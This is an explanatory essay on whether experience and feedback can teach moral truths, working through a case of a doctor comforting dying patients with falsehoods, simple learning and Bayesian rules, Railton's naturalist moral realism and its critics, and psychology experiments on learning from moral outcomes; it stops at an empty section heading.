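# Whether moral feedback is reliable enough to learn moral truth from experience

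## What learning a moral truth from experience would require

Moral feedback is information a person receives after an act or judgment that bears on whether it was morally right. Metaethics and moral psychology both study whether people ever receive such feedback and whether they could learn moral truths from it. Metaethics is the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and how anyone could know them, and moral psychology examines how people form and change moral judgments. In many crafts, feedback is plentiful. For example, a cook tastes the soup, and a trader who misprices her stock loses money within the week. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, provides comparable feedback in moral life.

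A doctor who treats people with incurable cancer might comfort her frightened patients by telling them falsehoods, such as that the next round of chemotherapy may cure them or that they have plenty of time. They thank her at once, and any harm comes later. One man reads his own scan report, realises that she misled him and stops believing anything she says. A woman puts off making her will and visiting her brother, then dies during treatment she would have refused if she had known the odds. The doctor hears from the man but never hears about what happened to the woman, because the woman's family doesn't know there was anything to complain about. If the doctor is acting wrongly, could she learn this from what happens to her afterwards?

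Clinical research gives some support to the first half of this story, that good news is quickly rewarded. In *Patient Perception of Physician Compassion*, Tanco, Rhondali and colleagues (2015) showed 100 patients with advanced cancer two four-minute videos in which actors played doctors talking to a patient who was too ill to benefit from more chemotherapy. Both doctors made five empathetic statements and held the same posture. One said explicitly that no further treatment options remained, while the other added vague remarks about treatments that might become possible if the patient grew stronger. Fifty-seven patients preferred the more hopeful doctor, 22 preferred the more explicit one and 21 had no preference. The patients also rated the hopeful doctor as more compassionate, with a median score of 15 against 23 on a scale from 0 (best) to 50 (worst). The trial is evidence that patients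 tend to prefer good news, but only indirect evidence that they are grateful for deception, because the hopeful doctor was vague but did not lie outright and the viewers were judging someone else's consultation.

Real consultations fit the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 people receiving chemotherapy for metastatic lung or colorectal cancer, which chemotherapy does not cure. They found that 69% of those with lung cancer and 81% of those with colorectal cancer did not report understanding this. Patients who gave their doctors a perfect score for communication had 1.9 times the odds of misunderstanding, compared with patients who gave a score below 80 out of 100. Weeks and colleagues had no record of what the doctors had said, so some patients may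 have already hoped for a cure before the consultation.

### The learning loop

For the doctor to learn from her patients, five things have to happen in order. She acts, the act has an outcome, some signal of that outcome reaches her, she attributes the signal to the act, and she revises what she believes or does. The process can fail at any of these steps.

Learning can fail at the act itself. If she gives every patient the same false comfort, she never sees what candour would have led to, and a learner who always repeats whatever has looked best so far may never discover that something else was better. Candour may well be less common. *Best Practices and Communication Strategies for Informing Oncology Patients About Treatment Discontinuation* describes a 2007 review of 46 studies by Hancock and colleagues, who found that most physicians supported full disclosure but often avoided conversations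 about the end of life or gave selective information, partly because they feared diminishing the patient's hope.

Outcomes depend on much besides the act. A patient may die before the falsehood harms him, or may have no affairs to settle, so a wrong act can have no bad outcome. Even when the outcome is bad, the doctor may never learn of it, as when the woman dies without seeing her brother. Learning from outcomes is especially hard with deception, because a successful falsehood also keeps its victim from complaining.

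Attribution raises what learning theorists call the credit assignment problem, which is how to work out which earlier act produced a later outcome. The man who has read his scan report may turn cold without saying why, and his doctor may attribute the coldness to his illness or to something a nurse told him. Even if she correctly traces it to her deception, she could conclude either that she should not deceive patients or that she should keep scan reports away from them. The episode fits both lessons equally well.

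### The simplest learning rule

Researchers often write the revision step as an equation:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

The "value" is how good the learner expects an act's outcome to be. The difference in brackets is the prediction error, which is the actual outcome minus the expected one. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the learner adds to the value each time. Suppose the doctor expects a comforting falsehood to bring 4 points of satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10, the patient's thanks bring her 9, and her learning rate is 0.2. Her new value is 4 + 0.2 × (9 − 4) = 5. After ten equally grateful patients, it is about 8.5. Then a patient who has discovered her lie confronts her, an outcome she rates at 1. The value falls to about 7 if she blames the falsehood, but doesn't change if she blames his temper.

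This is model-free learning, which assigns value directly to an act based on its past results. A model-based learner would instead learn what causes what and choose acts by their expected results.

The equation works with any outcome, moral or not. Over many rounds, the value settles near a running average of whatever quantity the learner enters, so a learner who enters gratitude ends up with a decent estimate of gratitude. Likewise, the "error" measures only how far the outcome differed from what the learner expected. The doctor's prediction error with her first patient was +5, a pleasant surprise, even though, by assumption, she had just wronged someone.

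### When a signal is reliable

A signal is reliable if it occurs clearly more often when the agent is in error than when she is not. If distress follows nine in ten of the doctor's falsehoods but also nine in ten of her honest conversations, she cannot learn from it which of the two is wrong.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. In its odds form, with the vertical bar read as "given", it runs:

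P(wrong | signal) / P(right | signal) = [P(wrong) / P(right)] × [P(signal | wrong) / P(signal | right)]

After a signal arrives, the odds that an act was wrong equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the signal's frequency after wrong acts to its frequency after right ones. Suppose the doctor starts at even odds, and complaints follow 6% of wrong acts and 2% of right ones. A single complaint then triples the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, so a signal can be reliable even if it is rare. If the patient doesn't complain, the odds are multiplied by 94/98, or about 0.96, so one patient's silence gives very little reassurance.

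Approval does badly by this measure if we assume that the hopeful message in the 2015 videos was morally worse than the plain one. After the hopeful message, 63 patients rated the doctor as trustworthy, compared with 39 after the plain one. Trust was therefore about 1.6 times as common after the worse act, and a doctor who took it as a sign that she had done right would move her judgment in the wrong direction each time.

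A second trial bears on whether bad news that comes later is more informative. In *The Effect of Message Content and Clinical Outcome on Patients' Perception*, Tanco, Azhar and colleagues had 128 patients watch similar videos and then read that the patient in them had fared worse. Ratings of the doctors' compassion did not change. Overall impressions fell for both the hopeful doctor and the plain one, as one would expect if viewers were reacting to the bad outcome itself. Viewers did become less likely to choose the hopeful doctor for themselves or their families, so the later news provided some information about the message, though not much.

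Patients' reactions show a similar overlap. In the focus groups reported in *What Should We Aim for when Addressing Uncertainty from Serious Illness?*, a patient recalled being angry that staff had not admitted they were uncertain, which had left her and her husband discussing end-of-life care without knowing how bad things were. But a clinician interviewed for *Outcomes of prognostication in people living with advanced cancer* described patients who had heard a poor prognosis and felt that the team had given up on them. A doctor can therefore lose patients' trust by either concealment or candour. Interviews like these cannot provide the two frequencies required for the formula.

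Even a large survey could not by itself show how often a signal follows wrong acts and how often it follows right ones, because someone must first sort the acts into wrong and right without using the signal under test. The figure of 1.6 above depends entirely on the assumption about which message was worse. The doctor lacks an independent check, a way to test a moral judgment without relying on the judgment itself, and philosophers dispute whether outcomes can ever provide one.

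### Getting what one wants, helping others, and acting rightly

The doctor gets a lot of practical feedback, meaning feedback on whether an act achieved what she wanted. If she wants calm consultations and grateful patients, this feedback promptly and accurately shows her that telling falsehoods works.

She might also learn what helps or harms her patients, which is an empirical matter, and some of the evidence goes against her. More than half of the studies in Hancock's review reported that patients whose doctors spoke openly received care closer to their own values and suffered less emotional distress. One clinician in the prognosis interviews described how such conversations lead to planning for future care. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier work which found that people with advanced cancer would accept a toxic treatment for a 1% chance of cure, but would refuse the same treatment if it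 offered a much longer life and no cure. A patient who wrongly believes that a cure is possible may therefore go through months of side effects from a treatment he would otherwise have refused.

Whether the doctor acts *rightly* is a further question, and moral feedback in the strict sense would have to bear on it. Suppose a very good trial found that deceived patients were calmer than the others, were treated no worse and were no less prepared for death. A utilitarian, who judges acts by the wellbeing they produce, might then approve of the falsehoods. Someone who thinks a doctor owes her patients the truth about their own bodies would say that she still wrongs them, and would not be mistaken about the trial. Similarly, giving an honest prognosis can cause a patient a terrible night without being morally wrong. Drawing a conclusion about wrongness from findings about harm requires a premise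 about which harms count and whether anything else does.

People disagree about whether some things count as harm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality* notes that harm plays a role in most theories of morality, while people argue over whether hurt feelings qualify and over acts that seem to harm nobody, such as eating disapproved food. If being misled about one's own death is itself a harm, the imaginary trial missed it, because the researchers measured only calm, treatment and preparation.

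### What would make the answer true

Philosophers also disagree about what a true answer to the doctor's question would be true *of*.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is wrong to deceive dying patients, it remains wrong even when the doctor, her patients and her whole profession approve. To learn this, she would have to bring her belief into line with the moral fact, and her patients' reactions could help her only to the extent that they vary with that fact.

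Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on what people would accept from some suitable standpoint. On one version, they depend on the principles that informed and impartial people would agree to live under. Gratitude is weak evidence on this view too, because the patient who thanks the doctor lacks the information that the standpoint requires. His response after reading his scan report would be better evidence, though he might by then be too angry to be impartial.

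Expressivists hold that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, rather than describe a moral reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* treats moral knowledge as, roughly, justified true belief, which makes it incompatible with non-cognitivism, the view that moral claims lack truth-value. It allows that expressivists may still call moral beliefs "true" in a deflationary sense, in which "it is true that deceiving patients is wrong" means no more than "deceiving patients is wrong." For the doctor, learning would then mean reaching attitudes that she can stand by when she is better informed and more consistent.

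Pragmatic naturalism avoids these questions by treating moral knowledge as mainly knowing how to live well together, which people do by settling problems collectively as they arise. One worry, raised in the same encyclopedia entry, is that this view may not offer a conception of truth suited to genuine moral knowledge. A hospital could become very good at settling disputes between doctors and patients, but at least for a realist, it would remain an open question whether its staff had learned anything from this about what doctors owe the dying.

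### Learning as a success term

An account of moral learning cannot set truth aside and study only how experience changes people's moral views. Railton (2017) gives the reason in *Moral Learning*: "Learning is a success term". Plenty of people come to believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but nobody can learn it, because it is false. If the gratitude of ten patients convinces the doctor that kind falsehoods are right, she has changed her mind, but she has learned this only if kind falsehoods are in fact right.

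Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, recognises the difficulty that this creates. A theory of moral learning now seems to need a verdict on which moral theory is correct, in apparent violation of David Hume's distinction between what is and what ought to be. He proposes to bracket many of the disputed questions and to work with criteria that a wide range of moral theories share. Scientists who back competing theories still have a scientific point of view in common, and he thinks that there is a moral point of view in the same sense. He gives it six marks:

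1. It is impartial.
2. It is general.
3. It is consistent or, more broadly, coherent.
4. It is independent of appeals to special authority.
5. It guides thought and action.
6. It is concerned, and not merely as a means to something else, with harm and benefit to those actually or potentially affected.

Science shares the first five, and only the last is specific to morality. Railton claims that harm and benefit bear directly on moral judgment in all the major ethical traditions, though he does not claim that they are the whole of morality. These traditions include duty-based theories, which typically forbid harming people and require aid to those in need, and virtue theories, which count beneficence and generosity as central virtues.

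A researcher could look for these marks in the doctor without first deciding whether the doctor is right to deceive patients. The researcher could ask whether the doctor would accept the same treatment from her own oncologist, whether she misleads all patients in a similar condition or only those likely to make a scene, and how she reconciles the practice with the consent forms she has them sign. The researcher could also ask whether the doctor defends the practice on grounds that anyone could weigh or by saying that her old professor did the same. A change of view that never altered what the doctor told anyone would lack the fifth mark. The sixth mark separates moral learning most clearly from practical learning, because a doctor who cares only about gratitude has no reason to attend to losses that no patient will report.

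The marks are not entirely neutral between moral outlooks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists loyalty and respect for authority among the values that people seem to hold everywhere, and reports that feminist philosophers often reject the standard of impartiality because they think it hides important knowledge that women have. Railton could reply that people can value loyalty, or obedience to parents, and still defend these values with reasons that outsiders can assess. That seems fair, but it will not satisfy a believer whose whole reason for doing something is that God commanded it.

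Meeting Railton's six criteria for moral inquiry also doesn't show that someone's conclusion is correct. Two doctors could meet all six and still disagree about whether to deceive dying patients. One might deceive them because she gives most weight to their fear, while the other tells them the truth because she gives most weight to their chance to decide how to spend their last months. Both would be engaged in moral inquiry, but at most one of them could have learned that her policy is right.

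## Railton's account of how experience corrects wants and social norms

Since people can meet Railton's six criteria and still be wrong, something else would have to push them toward the truth. Three decades earlier, in *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) had proposed two processes that might do this. He argued that people's wants tend to move toward what is good for them, because getting it usually makes them feel better. He also argued that a society's moral norms can move, much less dependably, toward what is good for everyone, because people whose interests the society neglects may eventually cause trouble. Neither process requires anyone to understand it.

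### Independence and feedback

Realists often defend the claim that certain facts exist by arguing that those facts would help explain experience. An external world, for example, would explain why people's sensations are stable and coherent and agree with other people's. Railton thinks this kind of argument succeeds only if the supposed facts have two features, independence and feedback. Facts are independent if they do not depend on what anyone thinks, or even on what anyone has good reason to think. They provide feedback if people can interact with them and the interaction shapes what people perceive, think and do.

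An engineer can be wrong about whether her bridge will carry a lorry, because its strength doesn't depend on her opinion. If it collapses, that will change how she builds the next one. Without that effect, she could stay wrong forever.

Railton explains how people could interact with wrongness by arguing that moral facts consist of natural facts about people and their circumstances, which have ordinary causes and effects. He starts with what is good for a single person, then turns to what is right.

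### What is good for a person

People often want things that they would not want if they knew more, so a person's wants don't determine what is good for him. Railton therefore imagines that each person, A, has an adviser, A+. A+ is A himself with complete and vivid knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings, unlimited powers of imagination, and no faults in reasoning from ends to means. A+ considers what he would want himself to want if he were in A's actual position. What A+ wants for himself doesn't matter, because his needs differ from A's. He has no use for a map because he already knows the way, but A may badly need one.

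A has an objective interest in something when facts about him and his circumstances would lead A+ to give this advice. Something is good for A, in a non-moral sense, if it satisfies one of his objective interests. A+'s opinion does not make it good. Railton compares A+ to an ideally informed observer who estimates a one-in-five chance of a certain rate of decay in a uranium sample. Her estimate depends on the physics, which would be the same without her. Likewise, the facts about A would be the same if nobody ever imagined A+, which gives Railton the independence he needs.

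Railton admits that the definition has awkward results. Some people may, by their nature, need unpleasant or even cruel things to flourish, and he would rather call those things morally bad than deny that they could be good for anyone. It is also unclear whether A+ would always give definite advice. Railton argues that A+ would, but his argument partly assumes that the order in which A learned the facts would make no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if". Philosophers still dispute the analysis, for example in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025).

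### Lonnie and the soda

Railton illustrates feedback about a person's good with Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves milk. He is homesick but also dehydrated, which he cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed adviser, would want him to want clear fluids.

Lonnie drinks the milk and soon feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a 7-Up sign in a shop window, goes in and drinks two bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves. He buys more on the way back to his hotel, drinks it that night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he falls ill abroad, he is somewhat inclined to look for 7-Up, or failing that a local lime soda or the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips, he has come to want clear liquids when he feels this way and has an aversion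 to milk.

Railton calls this process the wants/interests mechanism. Through trial and error, people keep wants that they can satisfy and that lead to satisfactory results. Lonnie's learning resembles model-free learning, because he never works out that he was dehydrated. His wants have still moved closer to his interests, even though he may believe that 7-Up has special powers, which would be a failure of credit assignment.

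The story also shows why Railton thinks people's interests themselves help explain what happens to them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same condition but wants clear liquids from the start, drinks them and perks up. Tad recovers sooner than Lonnie because his wants match his interests, whether through knowledge or luck. Being completely convinced that milk was good for him would not have made Lonnie any less ill.

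Railton's other examples are harder to read as ordinary practical feedback than the case of Lonnie, who may have wanted to feel better all along and merely learned a better way to do so. For example, an undergraduate who thinks he is cut out to be a mathematician takes courses in mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy, which suits him better. His experience changes what he aims at as well as how he pursues it.

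### Why the mechanism might exist, and where it fails

Railton's main reason for believing in the mechanism is evolutionary. Human beings act more from wants than from fixed instincts. If people were no more likely to feel good when their essential needs were met than when they were not, they would not have lasted long. By the earlier test for signals, people must feel better more often after acts that serve their basic interests than after acts that harm them. Railton compares this to the argument that human eyes should be able to detect things the size of predators and prey. He grants that both arguments have a "breezy plausibility" and claims only that they give reason to expect enough success for survival.

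Railton says human wants are so flexible that they may at any time differ from a person's interests by any amount. A person may never have the experiences that would reveal the gap, or may have too few of them to develop better wants. Railton thinks someone can live a normal lifespan without ever recognising some of his most fundamental interests, and that this is not rare. Culture helps because people can learn from the experience of earlier generations, but it can also instil wants that conflict with the interests of those who acquire them.

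The mechanism also becomes less reliable as the link between an act and its results becomes less direct. Lonnie feels worse soon after drinking milk, but someone whose diet slowly damages his heart may enjoy every meal for thirty years. Railton observes in a footnote that sugar consumption keeps rising even in societies that recognise sugar as a health hazard. If Lonnie started drinking 7-Up every day, the pleasant associations that once cured him could lead him to harm his health.

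Railton predicts, with some qualifications, that people should usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do and improve with experience. He also expects agreement about what is desirable to be greatest where people are most alike and where trial and error works well, as with basic needs. He claims only that these predictions fit widely held views, not that he has confirmed them. This is weak support, since many other theories would fit the same views.

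### From one person's good to what is right

Even a perfect wants/interests mechanism would not make anyone moral, because it fits a person's wants to their own interests. In one of Railton's examples, a worker who moves from the shop floor into management becomes less inclined to respond to employees' grievances than he had once wanted managers to be. His new role has given him new interests, and his wants have changed to match. Experience could teach a doctor that telling patients comforting falsehoods is wrong only if it reflected her patients' interests as well as her own.

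Railton therefore defines moral rightness from what he calls a social point of view. An arrangement is right to the degree that it approximates what people would rationally approve if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone potentially affected. He calls this standard social rationality. These interests are objective, so a dying woman's interest in seeing her brother counts even if she doesn't know time is short.

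Giving equal weight to interests requires some way of comparing them. Railton suggests asking whether, all else equal, satisfying one interest would matter more to me if I were A than satisfying another would if I were B. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly stable and similar answers. The resulting theory judges arrangements by their consequences and adds up benefits across people, but unlike classical utilitarianism, it doesn't assume that happiness is the only benefit that counts.

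Railton argues that a fact about what *ought* to happen can help explain what *does* happen. In his example, a roof collapsed because its rafters ought to have measured at least two inches by eight, but measured only two by six. Here "ought" means that a roof of that design needs the thicker rafters if it is to bear that much snow. Builders want their roofs to stay up, and snow brings down roofs that don't meet this standard, so the standard helps explain the collapse. Railton hopes to explain social instability in a similar way, by how far a society falls short of social rationality.

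### How neglected interests create pressure

Railton expects a potential for dissatisfaction and unrest to build up when a society gives too little weight to some group's interests. This potential may stay hidden for a long time because members of the group have grown up wanting only what the society lets them have, and so feel no frustration, or because they are too scattered, weak or afraid of repression to organise. Unrest becomes more likely if new experiences bring their wants closer to their interests, if they gain resources, if the society becomes less able to repress them, or if they stop believing that change is impossible.

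When these people and their allies do apply pressure, they push the society to give their interests more weight, both in its decisions and in the norms it teaches. Those interests had received too little, so this is pressure toward social rationality. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and movements for religious freedom, voting rights, civil rights and collective bargaining. He adds that such pressure has won concessions even in very hierarchical societies with no democratic institutions.

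The process can begin even if everyone in the society, including the neglected group, thinks it perfectly just. Railton still expects alienation, low morale and weakening respect for authority, and he thinks these may later help to explain why members of the group come to see the society as unjust. Lonnie's case is closely parallel, since he felt ill before he had any idea what was wrong with his choice of drink.

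People who rebel may not want a fairer society. Railton notes that many of the historians he relies on describe unrest as an attempt to restore something lost. Long-suffering groups often act only when someone threatens or denies their customary entitlements, and their stated aims are frequently local and conservative. Villagers might tolerate crushing rents for generations, then riot when the landlord fences off the common where they have always grazed their sheep. The riot may still lead to arrangements that give the villagers' interests more weight, but its timing and slogans are poor guides to what was most wrong with their treatment.

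### The historical tendencies

Railton describes three broad patterns in the history of moral norms that he thinks fit his account.

One of them, which he calls generality, is that the scope of people's moral categories has grown as they have gathered into larger units, from family bands to nation-states. Tribal peoples often use the same word for their own tribe and for humanity, and do not extend their full obligations to outsiders. Railton stresses that expanding societies often subjugated the people they absorbed, who had to fight for recognition.

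Railton calls another trend humanization. People have traced moral principles to the will of gods, codes of honour and the order of the cosmos, but nearly all contemporary moral theory connects these principles with effects on human interests.

A critic could say that Railton's evidence for both patterns is selective, because he measures moral development by looking at people who already share his outlook. By "contemporary" moral thought, he means the dominant views in universities and the common forms of public argument in societies with the most developed science. It is also possible that the growth of trade or of large states widened people's moral categories, rather than the protests of the neglected.

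The remaining pattern is a more demanding test because it concerns differences between moral questions. Railton expects norms to come closest to social rationality where almost everyone has similar interests, almost everyone can harm almost everyone else, and the benefits of restraint are obvious even in small groups. He cites rules against aggression, theft and promise-breaking, which developed early and have remained fairly stable, though people long applied them only within their own group. He expects slower and shakier progress where some people can do far more harm than others, or where the gains from cooperation are hard to see, as with slavery, caste, the treatment of women, authoritarian government and duties to help strangers.

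Railton expects, at most, an uneven long-run trend toward including the interests of groups that can mobilise to some degree or have others to represent them. Under some conditions he expects the opposite. He does not infer that moral progress is inevitable, because other forces may overwhelm the pressure for inclusion, and that pressure can bring some groups in while pushing others out. New World plantation slavery, which he counts among the most brutally exclusionary arrangements ever, arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. He also says that social feedback is less direct than the feedback Lonnie receives and more open to distortion by inequalities between people.

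Railton calls his historical accounts "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded", and concedes that they are too general to distinguish his theory of rightness from close rivals, such as one that gives extra weight to fair distribution. He proposes to treat history as something like experimental evidence about which practices better satisfy people's interests in which circumstances, though he does not think a norm is right simply because history produced it. He would also question any moral intuition, however firmly held, if pressures of this kind played no significant part in its origin.

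### Does unrest track interests or power?

Railton's definition gives everyone's interests equal weight, but there is no reason to expect those interests to put equal pressure on a society. To see how much this matters, suppose as a simple model that the pressure from a group equals the number of people in it, times what each has at stake, times their capacity to protest on a scale from 0 to 1.

A government plans a dam that would take 10 units of wellbeing from each of 1,000 farming families and give 20 units to each of 200 mill-owning families. The farmers would lose 10,000 units in total and the mill owners would gain 4,000, so by Railton's standard, the government should not build it. But if the farmers are scattered and their capacity to exert pressure is 0.1, while the mill owners' capacity is 1, the pressures are 1,000 against the dam and 4,000 in favour, and it goes ahead with little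 fuss. If a new road and a newspaper then raise the farmers' capacity to 0.5, their pressure rises to 5,000 and the government backs down, even though nobody's interests have changed.

Interests still matter in this model. If each farming family stood to lose more than 40 units from the dam, even the weak farmers would prevail. But people could be calm because they are well treated or because they are powerless, and an observer would need to know which.

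Some groups cannot protest at all. Railton mentions children and future generations, and explains that others exert pressure on their behalf because people count others' interests among their own, much as someone takes account of his own future self. This is plausible for children, whose parents often care about them intensely. But the pressure then depends on how much the people acting for a group care and how well they understand, and both can be a very poor match for the interests at stake. Dying patients are in a similar position, because they are scattered, ill and have little time to organise.

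Unrest can also mislead in the other direction. The mill owners may protest loudly when the government abandons the dam, even though this is the right decision by Railton's standard. A privileged group that loses an unjust advantage also loses a customary entitlement, and Railton says that such losses often provoke people to act.

Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, uses this difficulty to argue directly against Railton. In one of the three senses he considers, a society "discounts" a group's interests by leaving them unsatisfied. This may well cause unrest, but it is not always wrong, because interests conflict and even the best arrangement may leave some unsatisfied. In another sense, a society discounts interests by failing to count them equally, which may be wrong but need not cause unrest. Sinclair imagines a rich society whose lawmakers consider only high earners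 and yet happen to pass laws that satisfy everyone's interests.

The last possibility is that discounting a group's interests means both ignoring them and leaving them unsatisfied. Sinclair replies that the unsatisfied interests alone would still explain the unrest. He expects a deprived group to be just as restless whether lawmakers had considered its interests or ignored them, because learning that they had been considered would be little consolation. If he is right, the wrongness of the arrangement adds nothing to the explanation.

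Sinclair's reply to this last reading is weaker than the rest of the argument, because he offers no data on the empirical question of whether people who lose after a fair hearing are as restless as people nobody listened to. But his point about conflicting interests holds even if the answer favours Railton. Unrest can follow a right decision as well as a wrong one, so it may not be a reliable sign that a decision was wrong.

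The end of racial segregation in the United States shows how hard it is to separate interests from power. Leiter (2001), in *Moral Facts and Best Explanations*, reports that standard histories emphasise three causes. Black migration to the North created congressional districts in which Black voters had real power. Black veterans of the Second World War, frustrated that segregation kept them from using their GI Bill benefits, led local campaigns with newly empowered trade unionists. Most important, in Leiter's account, the American government needed to win support in Africa and Asia during the Cold War. The veterans' frustration is what Railton would predict from neglected interests, and the new voting power is one of the conditions that he says can release unrest. The Cold War motive fits less well, because it came from America's rivalry with the Soviet Union. Black Americans' interest in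 ending segregation was just as strong before that rivalry gave the government a reason to act.

### The best reply on Railton's behalf

Railton thinks the dominant moral views are unlikely to embody social rationality where large conflicts of interest coincide with large differences in power. He compares the moral realist with the scientific realist, who doesn't expect truth to emerge everywhere regardless of how people investigate. On this reading, power affects how easily others can detect neglected interests, and a careful observer can allow for it. Railton never claimed that the amount of unrest in a society measures its injustice.

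The observer could, for example, watch what happens when repression eases. If the farmers begin protesting about an old dam as soon as it is safe, they probably had a grievance all along, and their earlier silence was poor evidence that the dam was harmless. The observer could also look for signs that require less organisation than a protest, such as low morale and disregard for authority. This would be better evidence than a count of riots, but it would not reveal every neglected interest, especially if people had grown up not wanting what they lacked.

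A defender of Railton could answer Sinclair's point about conflicting interests by noting that the government could satisfy the mill owners only by imposing a larger loss on the farmers. If both groups were equally able to protest, building the dam would provoke more pressure than it removed. In the model, equal power always favours the option with the greater total benefit. This connects social rationality with stability, and it fits Railton's claim that norms against theft and aggression, areas in which almost anyone can hurt almost anyone else, are among the most successful.

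Actual societies rarely have equal power, so the observer would have to work out what the pressure would have been under equal power. That requires knowing what each group has at stake without relying on how loudly it complains. It also requires a reason to treat equal power as the right benchmark, which observing unrest does not provide. Railton's reason is his definition of rightness, which, as Leiter points out, needs a separate defence because Kantians and constructivists, among others, will reject it. Someone who believed that the farmers had a right to their land, whatever the total benefits, could accept everything Railton says about the causes of protest and still reject his account of why taking the land was wrong. She would also disagree with him about what to do if the mill owners stood to gain 11,000 units instead of 4,000.

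## How people change their moral choices after seeing outcomes

Railton supported his two mechanisms with stories about individuals and broad patterns in history. Neither shows directly what people do after one of their own moral choices turns out well or badly. Psychologists have begun to study this by asking people to make a series of moral choices and showing them the result of each. Their experiments build on the distinction between model-free and model-based learning, which comes partly from work on rats.

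### The rat and the lever

A rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Experimenters then give it an aversion to the pellets, for example by making it ill after it eats some, and return it to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A rat with only a little training now presses much less, but one that has pressed the lever hundreds of times tends to keep pressing, even though it would no longer eat the pellets.

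The well-trained rat behaves like a model-free learner. Hundreds of pellets have given lever-pressing a high value, and the illness hasn't lowered that value because it came after eating rather than after pressing. Under the learning rule given earlier, the value falls only when the rat presses and gets less than it expected. If pressing has a value of 10, each press now brings 0, and the learning rate is 0.1, the value is still 9 after one press and about 3.5 after ten. A model-based learner separately tracks what the lever delivers and how much it wants that thing, so it can stop without pressing again.

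A doctor whose patients have thanked her for comforting falsehoods throughout her career might tell one to a patient who has just asked for the plain truth.

### Valuing acts and valuing outcomes

*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) used this distinction to explain a well-known puzzle about moral judgment. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. Most people accept flipping a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. Few accept throwing a person in front of it, even though either action kills one person and saves five.

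Psychologists had often explained this as a conflict between emotion and reason. Cushman thought that explanation inadequate, because people must care about the five to want to save them, and must process a good deal of information to notice that only one of the acts involves bodily force. He proposed instead that people assign value to outcomes, such as a broken nose, through a model-based process, and to acts themselves, such as hitting, through a model-free one.

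In one experiment, Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic doll against a table. Narrowing of the blood vessels is a sign of aversion, and the participants' vessels narrowed more during these acts than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar movements that didn't imitate harm. They knew that nobody would get hurt, so Cushman concludes that they were reacting to the act itself. In later studies, people who said they would be upset by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save five, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. Distress at seeing a footballer break his leg predicted those judgments weakly or not at all.

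Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, made a similar proposal and described where the values might come from. A child who pushes another sees him cry and may be punished, and adults warn that pushing is wrong. Pushing people comes to have a negative value, which it keeps even when a push would save five lives. Crockett notes that model-free learning can lead to bad choices when an act that usually turns out badly would turn out well, or the reverse, but she thinks it is useful when there are too many possible consequences to think through.

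Crockett adds a third process, an automatic tendency to draw back from anything that predicts something bad. She suggests that this can stop people from thinking through a chain of events, which might explain why they object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect. If a man's body must stop the trolley, his death comes before the rescue, and someone who stops thinking at the death never considers the five survivors. If he is just standing on the side track, that person can ignore his death and still consider the survivors.

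These accounts fit many known findings, but they also predict that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgments, all else being equal. Few researchers had tested this prediction, and Ayars (2016) pointed out that there was little evidence for it. She also objected that people learn to dislike many acts without thinking them wrong. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) discusses how far anyone should trust intuitions that come from such learning.

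### Thirteen dilemmas with consequences

Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, deliberately varied the outcomes people saw. Across four experiments, 2,328 participants each faced 13 dilemmas, most of them adapted from real events. In each dilemma, they could follow a moral rule or break it for the option that cost-benefit reasoning favored, meaning the one with the best expected results overall. For example, they had to decide whether to buy stolen financial records that would convict tax evaders, or whether to quit a job that involved testing vaccines on animals.

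In one dilemma, the participant is halfway up a rope ladder on a sinking ferry. A man just below is frozen with fear or cold and blocking everyone behind him. Pushing him off will probably kill him but let the others escape. Participants rated how morally right it would be to push him, chose whether to do it, read what happened, and then rated how good or bad the outcome was.

The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two groups. In the cost-benefit group, the option that cost-benefit reasoning favoured always turned out well overall and the rule-following option always turned out badly. In the rule group, the reverse was true. The ferry story could therefore end in four ways:

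| Group | Push the man | Leave him |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit | He dies and the others escape | He stays frozen, and he and the others die |
| Rule | He takes the ladder down with him, and he and the others die | He stumbles and falls to his death, and the others escape |

The man dies in every version. Participants saw only the result of the option they chose.

In the first experiment, the share of cost-benefit choices in the cost-benefit group rose from 51.8% in the first dilemma to 68.2% in the last. In the rule group, it fell from 55.7% to 44.3%. Choices moved in the same directions in all four experiments. The groups differed only in what had followed their earlier choices, so this is the sort of evidence that Ayars had found lacking.

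Participants' ratings of moral rightness changed less than their choices. In the first experiment, the change was statistically significant in the cost-benefit group and just short of significant in the rule group. In the second, neither group changed significantly, although an analysis across the experiments found an overall effect. Maier and colleagues suggest that some people took the question to be about the act itself, regardless of its consequences. If so, the outcomes changed these people's willingness to act more than their beliefs about what was right.

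### Did people's general moral attitudes change?

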